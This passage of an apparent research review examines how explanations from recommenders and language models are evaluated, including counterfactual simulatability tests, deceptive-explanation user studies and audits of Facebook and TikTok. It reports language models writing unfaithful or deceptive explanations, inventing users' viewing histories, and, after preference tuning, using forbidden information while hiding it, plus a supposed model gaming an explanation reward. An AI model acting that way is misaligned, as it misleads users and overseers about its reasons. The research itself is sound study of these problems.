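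The baseline had the lowest average error, 1.09 points, compared with 1.78 for the non-personalized features and 1.69 for the personalized ones. But 28.9% of the time, people who saw the baseline gave no first rating because they had no opinion. The average error excludes these cases, so an explanation can look accurate because it gives the people it would otherwise have misled too little information to form an opinion.

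Tintarev and Masthoff considered replacing each missing rating with an error of 6, the worst possible, or 3, the worst for someone who picks the middle of the scale. They rejected both. The first treats having no opinion as being completely wrong, and the second hides the fact that the explanation told the person too little. Working out both from their published averages shows how much the choice matters:

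| Explanation | No first rating | Average error | If missing ratings count as 3 | If missing ratings count as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.9% | 1.09 | 1.64 | 2.51 |
| Non-personalized features | 7.0% | 1.78 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| Personalized features | 11.4% | 1.69 | 1.84 | 2.18 |

The baseline goes from best to worst depending on how the missing ratings count.

The measure also rewards cautious guesses. Suppose people would rate half of the films 3 and the other half 5. An explanation that tells them nothing might lead them to guess 4 every time, with an average error of 1. Another explanation might lead them to guess 1 for the first half and 7 for the second. Its average error is 2, yet people using it to choose between a film from each half would pick the better one every time.

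Something similar probably happened with the short films. First ratings in the baseline group clustered near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 1.53 for the non-personalized features and 1.26 for the personalized ones. The baseline's low error is therefore poor evidence that it helped people judge films. A fair test has to measure how many people could answer and whether they could tell better items from worse ones, as well as the size of their errors.

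The study shows that even a short explanation helps people form an opinion. They gave no rating 35.6% of the time when they saw only a film's title, but only 15.9% of the time after they saw an explanation. The study also shows that people don't always like personalized explanations. Many of the films were animations, so the personalized explanations often named voice actors nobody recognised, and people no longer preferred these explanations.

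These experiments confirm that an explanation's aims can conflict. Herlocker's most persuasive chart did badly on effectiveness, and the most satisfying camera explanation led to worse judgments than a less satisfying one. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people consider overestimates less helpful than underestimates, especially for expensive products, so a persuasive explanation can also reduce customers' goodwill toward a shop after they receive the product.

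### Choosing which true things to mention

*Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) tested what happens when someone slants the selection on purpose. The 129 participants marked which of 400 films they had seen and how much they liked them. A combination of three recommenders used these ratings to rank the films each participant hadn't seen. In each of 12 tasks, participants were offered three films, one each from the top, middle and bottom third of their ranking, and chose one to watch on a journey.

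The explanations used short phrases from real reviews, such as "full of action" or "predictable". A neutral explanation had two positive phrases and two negative ones. In the slanted tasks, one of the three films had three or four positive phrases, or three or four negative ones, and the other two had neutral explanations.

| Film | Chosen with neutral explanations | Chosen when its own explanation was positive | Chosen when its own explanation was negative |
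|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle third | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Bottom third | 32% | 38% | 21% |

Balog and colleagues emphasise two results. People were 9% less likely to choose the film they should have liked most when given a negative explanation (a fall from 40% to 37%), and 19% more likely to choose the film they should have liked least when given a positive one (a rise from 32% to 38%). The 9% and 19% are relative changes. The margins of error are 7 to 9 percentage points, so neither change is distinguishable from chance.

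Comparing positive explanations with negative ones gives better evidence. People chose the bottom film 38% of the time when its explanation was positive and 21% when it was negative, and the margins of error for these figures do not quite overlap. The gap was wider when the phrases appeared as a list with thumbs up and down (40% against 19%) than when a language model rewrote them as sentences (35% against 23%).

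Choosing the bottom film may not have been a mistake. The ranking was only a recommender's estimate, without an explanation people chose the top film only 43% of the time, and they never watched the films. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change choices, but not how often it makes people worse off.

A language model that recommends shoes has the same freedom. Almost any running shoe has a few good features and a few bad ones, so a model could write an accurate case for whichever brand it favours. Checking each sentence would not reveal the slant, because every sentence would be true. (The application is an inference.)

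### From rating a film to predicting a model

The two-rating test needs a different second step to test explanations of a model's preferences, because trying a shoe reveals nothing about the model that recommended it. Instead of watching the film or trying the shoe, people would see what else the model chooses.

An adapted test would work like this:

1. A reader sees one of the model's choices and an explanation of it.
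2. The reader predicts which option the model will choose in some new pairs.
3. The researchers run the model on those pairs and count the correct predictions.
4. They repeat this without the explanation and take the difference.

benefit = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

In an invented example, researchers compare two explanations for a model's recommendation of a shoe. Readers give "This shoe has the best cushioning for your joints" 4.6 out of 5 and "It is from a specialist running brand" 3.1, because the first is about their needs and the second sounds like snobbery.

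The test has ten new pairs, each with one specialist shoe and one from a mass-market brand. In four pairs the specialist shoe has better cushioning, and in the other six the mass-market shoe does. The model chooses the specialist shoe in nine pairs, including all four where it has better cushioning.

| | Four pairs where the specialist shoe has better cushioning | Six pairs where it has worse cushioning | Total correct |
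|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4 | 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Explanation B | 4 | 5 | 9 of 10 |
| No explanation | 3 | 3 | 6 of 10 |

Readers like explanation A better, but it makes them 10 percentage points worse at predicting the model than they would be with no explanation, while B makes them 30 points better. A might still be true of the shoe.

If the researchers had used only the first four pairs, A and B would have tied with perfect scores. The test therefore needs pairs in which the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

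It also needs to allow for randomness. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different outputs to the same input. If a model chooses Brooks 80% of the time in one pair, even a reader who understands the model perfectly will mispredict about one run in five. To separate readers' mistakes from the model's inconsistency, researchers could run each pair many times and ask readers to predict how often the model will choose each option.

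### A test from 2023 and its missing comparison

Researchers call this kind of test counterfactual simulatability. Simulating a model means predicting its outputs, and the counterfactuals are the new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said it wasn't.

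Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each explanation. They kept the questions whose answers the explanation implied and calculated precision, the share for which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer. When people inferred the answers to yes/no general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. As a check, they forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation.

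A second task was to pick the better of two replies to an online post, which is close to the question of why a model prefers one answer. Precision for GPT-4 was higher here, at 92 to 93%. But GPT-4 also made the inferences in this task, in place of people. And the study had no condition without explanations, so nobody knows how much the explanations contributed. A reader who simply guessed that the model would pick the better reply might do well too, particularly a reader that was the same model. (This objection is an inference from the design.)

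Chen and colleagues' most useful result is that people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with the explanations' precision (about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). Noise in the ratings can't fully account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at almost 0.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model on human approval may not make its explanations more informative about the model. The camera study suggests the same for explanations of products.

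*Do Models Explain Themselves?* covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the test to open-ended writing, where no reader could predict the exact words. An explanation can still help readers predict some of the content, such as whether a summary will mention an opening ceremony. In the same way, a runner could predict that an answer will name a specialist brand.

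### More confident, hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first before seeing GPT-4's explanation and then after.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
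|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

People became much more confident and barely more accurate. The gain amounts to about 15 extra correct predictions in 700, which could be chance.

Participants' comments show that people predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that applied to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

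The choice of new questions also mattered. Adding background facts to the original question led to a gain of 6 percentage points, while using questions written by GPT-3.5 led to a loss of 2 points.

Language models seemed to benefit far more than people. When Hong and Roth had two models make the predictions, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. Unlike people, the models could decline to predict, so part of the gain may come from declining less often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Either way, a gain for a language model isn't good evidence that people would gain.

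### What a predicting model learns from an explanation

Most of the recent tests use language models instead of people to read the explanations, because human studies are slow and expensive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behavior made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting that behavior. Explanations from the best explainers corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would correct a third of them, because errors would fall from 30% to 20%.

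That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the information is about the particular model. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They asked three small open models questions about Wikipedia passages, and had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The step-by-step reasoning that Llama 3 wrote for the first question raised the share of exactly correct predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points. It also raised the share for the other two models, by an average of 18.2 points.

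About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama 3. The reasoning probably helped GPT-5-mini work out what the passage implied, and so what any competent model would answer. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar result when models predicted their own behaviour. The corresponding control for Brooks would be to show readers another model's explanation and check whether they predict the first model just as well.

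Hong and Roth also compared ways of presenting evidence. They used a separate method to find the part of the passage that most affected the model's answer. Quoting the most influential sentence in a stiff template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences…") raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the selected evidence as a fluent explanation raised it by only about 2 points, and explanations that the models wrote after answering raised it by 3 to 4. People would presumably like the fluent rewrite more, but it was not more informative.

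*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a reader that is itself a language model can bypass the explanation. If it already knows how models like the target tend to answer, it can score well even when the explanation is poor. Subtracting the score it gets without an explanation helps, but the explanation may still have raised the score by giving a hint about the task rather than information about the model.

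### Prediction is not the same as faithfulness

An explanation can pass the prediction test without naming the cause. Suppose that specialist shoes usually cost more, and a model explains that it prefers expensive shoes. Readers would predict most of its choices correctly even if price had no effect. Only pairs with a cheap specialist shoe and an expensive mass-market one would expose the error, and somebody has to think of including them. (The example is invented.)

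A faithful explanation can also fail to help people judge a recommendation. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of the model's weights, which is perfectly faithful by definition but doesn't help a human reader. Finding the cause of a recommendation still requires an experiment that rewrites or removes parts of the input.

For some purposes, an explanation only needs to help people predict what a model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) defines a useful explanation this way, and gives the example of a model whose explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'." That would be a poor rule, but if the explanation is accurate, a developer can use it to predict that the model will refuse some harmless questions and answer some harmful ones.

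The same paper proposes using the test for training, by rewarding explanations that let an outside reader predict the model's behaviour. This is a better target than how much people like the explanation. But a model could earn the reward in two ways, by describing its choices more accurately or by making choices that are easier to describe. A model that always recommended Brooks would be very easy to explain, and no help to a runner whose feet don't fit the shoe. (The danger is an inference from the objective.)

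## User experiments: do people notice when an explanation is false?

The explanations in the older book, camera and film experiments were true. A language model can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, even with no information about how the recommender made it. Newer experiments test how people respond to such reasons and to false explanations.

### Reasons from a writer that didn't know the reason

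Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used a recommender that follows links through a network of users, films, genres, actors and directors until it reaches a film to recommend. The path it follows is a built-in explanation for the recommendation. For example, one path ran from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre drama, and then to *Dark Water*.

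The researchers had gpt-oss-120b explain each of 989 recommendations in response to 18 prompts. The prompts varied in what they told the model about the reader's expertise, and in whether they included the user's viewing history and the recommender's path. Some asked for an explanation that would make the system more transparent. When a prompt had no information about the user's tastes, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other language models did the same.

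Wardatzky and colleagues then showed five of the 18 kinds of explanation to 216 people. Each person read eight explanations of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." Fourteen language models rated the explanations on the same statements.

| What the prompt gave the writing model, besides the film | People's average rating | Language models' average rating |
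|---|---|---|
| Instructions to write for a lay reader and increase transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same instructions and the user's history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Instructions to write for a lay reader and the user's history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The user's history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Only the explanations in the last row had any information about why the recommender chose the film, and people liked them least. They gave the highest ratings to explanations from a model that had neither the path nor the user's history. The first two rows differ only in whether the model had the real history, and their ratings were almost the same.

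People also rated explanations as more transparent when the prompt had asked for transparency, although none of those explanations used any information about the recommender. Of the six statements, they agreed most strongly with the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations (3.78 on average).

Participants had little chance of catching the false claims, because they were rating explanations written for someone else. Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge that people might spot false information more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. The study therefore shows that people don't penalise claims they can't check, but not that they would accept false claims about themselves.

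The low rating for the path explanations may also be partly fair. "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and so is *Dark Water*" (an invented wording) is a weak reason to watch a film, so it should score badly on persuasiveness even if it accurately explains the recommendation.

### Do people just prefer longer explanations?

The path explanations averaged about 28 words, the shortest of the 18 kinds, while the longest kind averaged about 150. People gave higher ratings to longer explanations, with a correlation of 0.458, and to explanations that were harder to read. One objection is therefore that people were rewarding length and detail, and that the missing path did not affect their ratings.

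The correlation can't settle this. People rated 100 explanations, 20 of each kind. Suppose that the 20 path explanations were the shortest and the lowest rated, and that length made no difference at all among the other 80. The correlation would still be about 0.48. A figure of 0.458 is therefore what we might see if people disliked short explanations, or if they disliked the path explanations for some other reason. (This calculation assumes that the reported correlation covers those 100 explanations.)

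The language models rated all 18 kinds of explanation, including longer ones that used the path. Explanations from prompts with both the path and the user's history scored 0.25 points higher on average than the short path explanations, while the four kinds in the table that didn't use the path scored 0.87 to 0.98 points higher. So length probably explains part of the gap in the language models' ratings, but not all of it. People never rated the longer path explanations. A fair test would show them a path explanation and an invented one of the same length.

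### Language models as judges of explanations

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, but the models in this study did not catch what people missed. Like the people, the models rated the path explanations lowest, and they gave the unfounded explanations the second-highest rating of the five.

The judges disagreed widely about exact scores. Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The 14 judges' alpha never exceeded 0.30 for any statement or kind of explanation, and it was 0 or below for the statement about identifying wrong recommendations.

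The judges agreed more about order. The average rank correlation between two judges was 0.66, which means they put about 83% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. But the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.87 depending on the two judges.

People agreed with one another even less than the judges did, with alphas of 0.04 to 0.11. The judge closest to the human ratings, a version of Grok, had an alpha of 0.45 and a rank correlation of 0.41 with those ratings. Larger models generally came closer to the human ratings than smaller ones. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that a large model could help choose which explanations to test on people, but that someone should check the facts separately, because neither people nor language models reliably notice factual errors.

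The explanation also affected how the judges rated the film. One statement was that the recommended film was of high quality and fitted the user's taste. The judges rated the same films each time, and only the explanations changed, yet DeepSeek's average rating for this statement ranged from 1.33 to 3.11. Unfounded explanations could therefore still win when language models replace people as judges of preference data. (This is an inference.)

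### False explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that argue for a falsehood, whereas nobody in Wardatzky and colleagues' study was trying to mislead anyone. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, an older language model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for true and false headlines, so each headline had one honest explanation and one deceptive one.

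The 589 participants rated how true each of 20 statements was, from 1 to 5. They then saw feedback from an AI system, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their ratings. Some people saw only a label ("This is false"), while others saw the label with an explanation. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of a wrong label alone.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, or more than 40% each.

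Some people did notice bad logic. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when the stated reason didn't support the conclusion, even if the reason was true. They found no clear difference for true headlines. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking didn't significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

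The paper's title refers to a different result, which is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did (by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones). This is weaker evidence that deception is more persuasive. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare labels avoids this problem, because the wrong label pushes both groups in the same direction. (The objection is an inference from the scale.)

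### False about the film or false about the system

In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) argue that an explanation of a recommendation misleads when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. They count an explanation as inaccurate if it misstates a fact about the item or misrepresents how the system chose it.

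Both of their examples concern *The Bourne Identity*. In the first, a system that matches films by their content recommends it to someone who liked *Casino Royale*, with the explanation that it is "also in Paris", which is a factual error. In the second, a system that compares users gives the film's spy protagonist as the reason. This explanation is true of the film but unfaithful, like "It is a funny comedy."

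For the second case, Maes and colleagues suggest saying that people who liked action films with a spy protagonist also liked this one. Even this explanation mentions spies, though a recommender that only compares users' ratings has no information about whether a film has spies in it. A faithful explanation would leave out the spies and be duller.

Maes and colleagues argue that language models often write plausible inaccuracies, that these persuade people, and that recommendation explanations will therefore mislead users into trusting the system and accepting poor recommendations. As evidence that inaccuracies persuade people, they cite Danry and colleagues, whose participants were judging news, not choosing films. People might question a film site less than a fact-checker, or care less about what it says. Maes and colleagues present no experiment, and they call for studies that measure both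 an explanation's accuracy and its effect on what people accept.

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) provides evidence on persuasion. The 759 participants marked which films they had seen, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended others. One group saw no explanation, another saw a generic explanation of the film's appeal, and a third saw an explanation that tied the film to their viewing history, for instance by comparing *Interstellar* to *Inception* and *Gladiator*. The two kinds of explanation were similar in length.

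| Average rating (1 to 7) | No explanation | Generic | Tied to viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Transparency, trust and ability to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |

Explanations that tied the film to people's history made them more interested in watching it and made the recommendation seem more transparent. Generic explanations appeared to make people slightly less interested, but that effect wasn't statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each person giving several ratings.

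The experiment didn't test whether the explanations were true. Participants had said which films they had watched, not whether they liked them, so an explanation could appeal to a taste the reader didn't have, a risk Feng and colleagues warn about. GPT-4 Turbo had used the viewing history to choose the film, so the links it gave could be the real reasons for its choice, but the researchers didn't check this by changing the history. The result shows that explanations can persuade by citing similarity to familiar films, without being longer, and a language model can invent such a similarity as easily as it can report a real one.

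### More trust and better-placed trust

People's trust in a chatbot is better placed when they accept more of its correct answers or reject more of its wrong ones, without getting worse at either. Following its advice more often doesn't necessarily mean they are using it better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured acceptance of correct answers and rejection of wrong ones separately.

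In one experiment, 308 people received difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The explanations came from ChatGPT, which would produce an argument for either answer.

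| What people saw | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with the wrong answers in the first row because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was bigger for right answers, but they don't report that difference as significant. Adding sources instead helped people place their trust better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

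When explanations came without sources, people rated them almost the same whether Theta's answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale for how well Theta justified its answer, these explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With sources added, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44.

Whether explanations or sources help more depends on how often the chatbot is right:

share of correct decisions = chatbot's accuracy × agreement when right + (1 − chatbot's accuracy) × disagreement when wrong

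At Theta's accuracy of 50%, this gives 47.7% with explanations and 52.6% with sources. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 72.1% and 69.2%. Explanations give better results than sources once accuracy exceeds about 75%. So an explanation that only increases trust can improve decisions when the chatbot is usually right, although it makes the chatbot's errors harder to catch.

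The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot's sources sometimes aren't. Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. In three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, the details conflicted with the answer. For example, one explanation answered yes to the question about Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, and with only three questions, the choice of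 questions could account for some of the difference. They suggest that software could highlight contradictions for readers.

Explanations sometimes do help people judge when to trust a model's predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with four kinds of AI support. Those who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best result of the four on both measures. They also rated those explanations highest for clarity and trust, so in this case the ratings matched performance.

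One likely reason for the different result is that LSAT questions test reasoning about a passage, so readers can check each step against the text, which they can't do for a fact like the population of Brazil. This explanation is an inference. Even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

Making people more suspicious isn't enough. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which methods for discouraging over-reliance on language models reduced it but didn't improve appropriate reliance.

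All these experiments concern whether an answer is right, not why the chatbot gave it. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked about its explanations. Nine thought the explanations described, at least somewhat faithfully, how ChatGPT had reached its answer. Only three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. For someone who asks why a chatbot recommends Brooks, the equivalent of a source would be a record of tests in which changing the prompt changed the recommendation.

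### What happens if developers train on the ratings

Suppose that a developer turned ratings like Wardatzky and colleagues' into preference pairs. The invented explanation would often be the chosen answer and the path explanation the rejected one. A reward model trained on the pairs would receive only the text, with no indication of which explanation had the recommender's path behind it. It would therefore learn to reward whatever the popular explanations have in common, such as length and confident claims about the reader's taste. Tuning a language model on that reward would make such explanations more common, whether or not they were faithful. (This is a prediction from how preference tuning works, not a result.)

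The best-known experiment on a related question has serious problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reward model instead of human raters to train a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. After training with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, people approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7% before the training.

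In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model had never received the stories, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model being trained had received extracts so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. When Chandna and colleagues reran this setting with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without restoring the missing text, it learned very little. They didn't repeat the part with human raters, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead.

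Their criticism is convincing as far as answers to questions are concerned, because a competent developer would give the reward model the story. But an explanation of a model's own preference has no story to hand over, and neither a rater nor a reward model can judge its faithfulness from the text alone. The setup that Chandna and colleagues call a bug is therefore close to the normal situation when people rate explanations for faithfulness. (The comparison is an inference.)

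A direct test would tune a model on people's ratings of its explanations and measure how faithful the explanations are before and after. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar test with reward models in place of people. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, maths problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, the model was told to complete a sentence about someone's profession with "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes.

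The researchers tested whether the model used the forbidden information by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Before any further training, access to the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of answers that disclosed its use rose by only 1.6 points. The reward models gave high scores to correct answers but lower scores to those that disclosed using the solution, so the best strategy was to use it without disclosing it.

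Ferreira and colleagues first had a reward model pick the best of 16 answers. On the pronoun task, stereotypical choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But the advantage over the comparison condition shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the selected answers relied more on the forbidden solution.

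They then tuned the model with DPO, pairing the answers the reward models scored highest and lowest. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information affected the tuned model's answers more than the original model's, while its admissions of using that information fell or didn't rise as much. This is good evidence that preference tuning can make explanations less faithful when raters dislike the true reason. It doesn't show how much this happens when the true reason is merely boring, as with the film recommender's path.

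To address this, they ran the counterfactual test during training, checking whether the answer changed when the solution was removed, and gave the reward model the result along with the explanation. The reward model could then penalise an explanation that left out the solution's influence on the answer. In both tasks, this made the model less likely to write misleading explanations.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that drops opinions about the explanation altogether. It inserts a piece of information into the prompt, checks whether the model's decision changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions the insertion:

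reward = 1 if the decision changed and the explanation mentions the insertion, or if neither happened; otherwise 0

A charming explanation earns nothing extra under this rule. The rule does treat influence as all or nothing, though. Suppose that adding "my physiotherapist likes Brooks" to the prompt raises a model's chance of recommending Brooks from 60% to 90%, and that it recommends Brooks both times. An explanation that mentions the physiotherapist would be accurate, but it would get a reward of 0 because the decision didn't change. Comparing the probabilities instead of the decisions would give it credit. (The example and the suggested change are inferences from the formula.)

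## Deployed systems: explanations checked from outside and developers' own accounts

Companies choose what to include when they explain their products to the public. Outside researchers have checked the reasons that Facebook and TikTok give for showing a particular ad or video. AI developers have published accounts of how a few unwanted traits got into their models, but those accounts are much harder to check.

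### Buying ads to learn the true reason

Facebook offers a "Why am I seeing this?" button beside each ad. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested its explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) by buying ads themselves. Facebook advertisers define their audience by attributes, such as an interest in photography. Because the researchers had chosen the attributes, they knew what a complete explanation would include. They aimed the ads at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that collected the explanations. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

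Facebook's explanations usually gave one reason as a fact and then listed others that "may" apply. In 79 campaigns the researchers targeted users who had two or three attributes at once, but Facebook never stated more than one. When two attributes were of the same type, Facebook stated the more common one in all 52 explanations collected. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it mentioned only video games.

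The more common attribute is also the less informative one. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, naming the first rules out only 10% of users as possible targets, while naming the second rules out 99%. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding one of the same type that almost everyone has.

The "may" part was sometimes wrong. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near a particular place. That place was always where the user was at the time. Andreou and colleagues suspect that Facebook filled in the location automatically and don't think the company meant to mislead anyone.

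The stated reason would at least pass a counterfactual test, because someone without an interest in video games would have been outside the ad's audience. An interest in photography, which Facebook left out of its explanation, would pass the same test. Even a full list of attributes would explain only the advertiser's part of the decision, because Facebook also runs an auction to decide which ads each person sees. Andreou and colleagues didn't study the auction.

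According to Quartz, Facebook replied that when it reviews ads before they appear, it aims to catch advertisers who disguise their targeting. That might prevent some abuse, but it gives users no more information. Facebook has since changed the feature, announcing in July 2019 that the button would show more of the interests and categories that had matched a user to an ad. Meta's AI now does more to find an ad's audience, so an explanation that lists the advertiser's choices presumably covers less of why a user sees the ad than it did in 2018.

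### Comments that nobody made

TikTok explains why its recommender chose a video, so outsiders can't check the explanation against an advertiser's choices. Social Media Today reported that when TikTok introduced these explanations, it listed the kinds of reasons they could include, such as what the user watches, likes, shares, searches for and comments on.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to compare TikTok's reasons for recommending videos with what the accounts had done. One account never commented on anything, but TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos recommended to it.

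This proves that those explanations were false, but the method can't show that an explanation is true. Mousavi and colleagues controlled what the accounts did, but not how the recommender used that activity. If the account had commented on one cooking video, the same reason beside another cooking video would have seemed correct, even if the recommender had ignored the comment. The 34% therefore covers only one detectable kind of error, so the share of unfaithful explanations could be higher.

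They also found that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country." These may be true, but a reason given for every recommended video doesn't help a user understand why they got a particular one.

A more recent audit suggests how to go further. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how much control users have over TikTok's feed by cloning test accounts, so that several accounts had identical histories. Researchers could use the same design to test explanations. One clone would comment on cooking videos and the other wouldn't, and if their feeds stayed the same apart from ordinary random variation, the comments weren't the reason for anything in them. (This use of the method is an inference.)

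Audits also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that results from a single round of testing often hold only in the short term, because they depend on the method and on the platform's algorithms and content at the time. The 34% figure may therefore no longer be accurate for TikTok.

### What European law asks for

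Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The description must include the most important criteria for deciding what to suggest, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. Under Article 37, the largest platforms must pay for independent audits of their compliance with the Act at least once a year.

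Main parameters are a global explanation, so a user can't work out from them why the system made a particular recommendation. Suppose a video app discloses that viewing time counts most and likes count second. If a user watches every video to the end, the app can't use viewing time to tell which videos they prefer, so likes alone may determine their recommendations. In that case the disclosure, though accurate, would lead the user to think viewing time was the reason.

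The Act requires more for ads. Under Article 26, platforms must let users go directly from an ad to information about the main parameters used to decide who sees the ad. Article 27 has no equivalent for individual recommendations, so a platform could publish an accurate list of parameters and still put a false reason beside a video.

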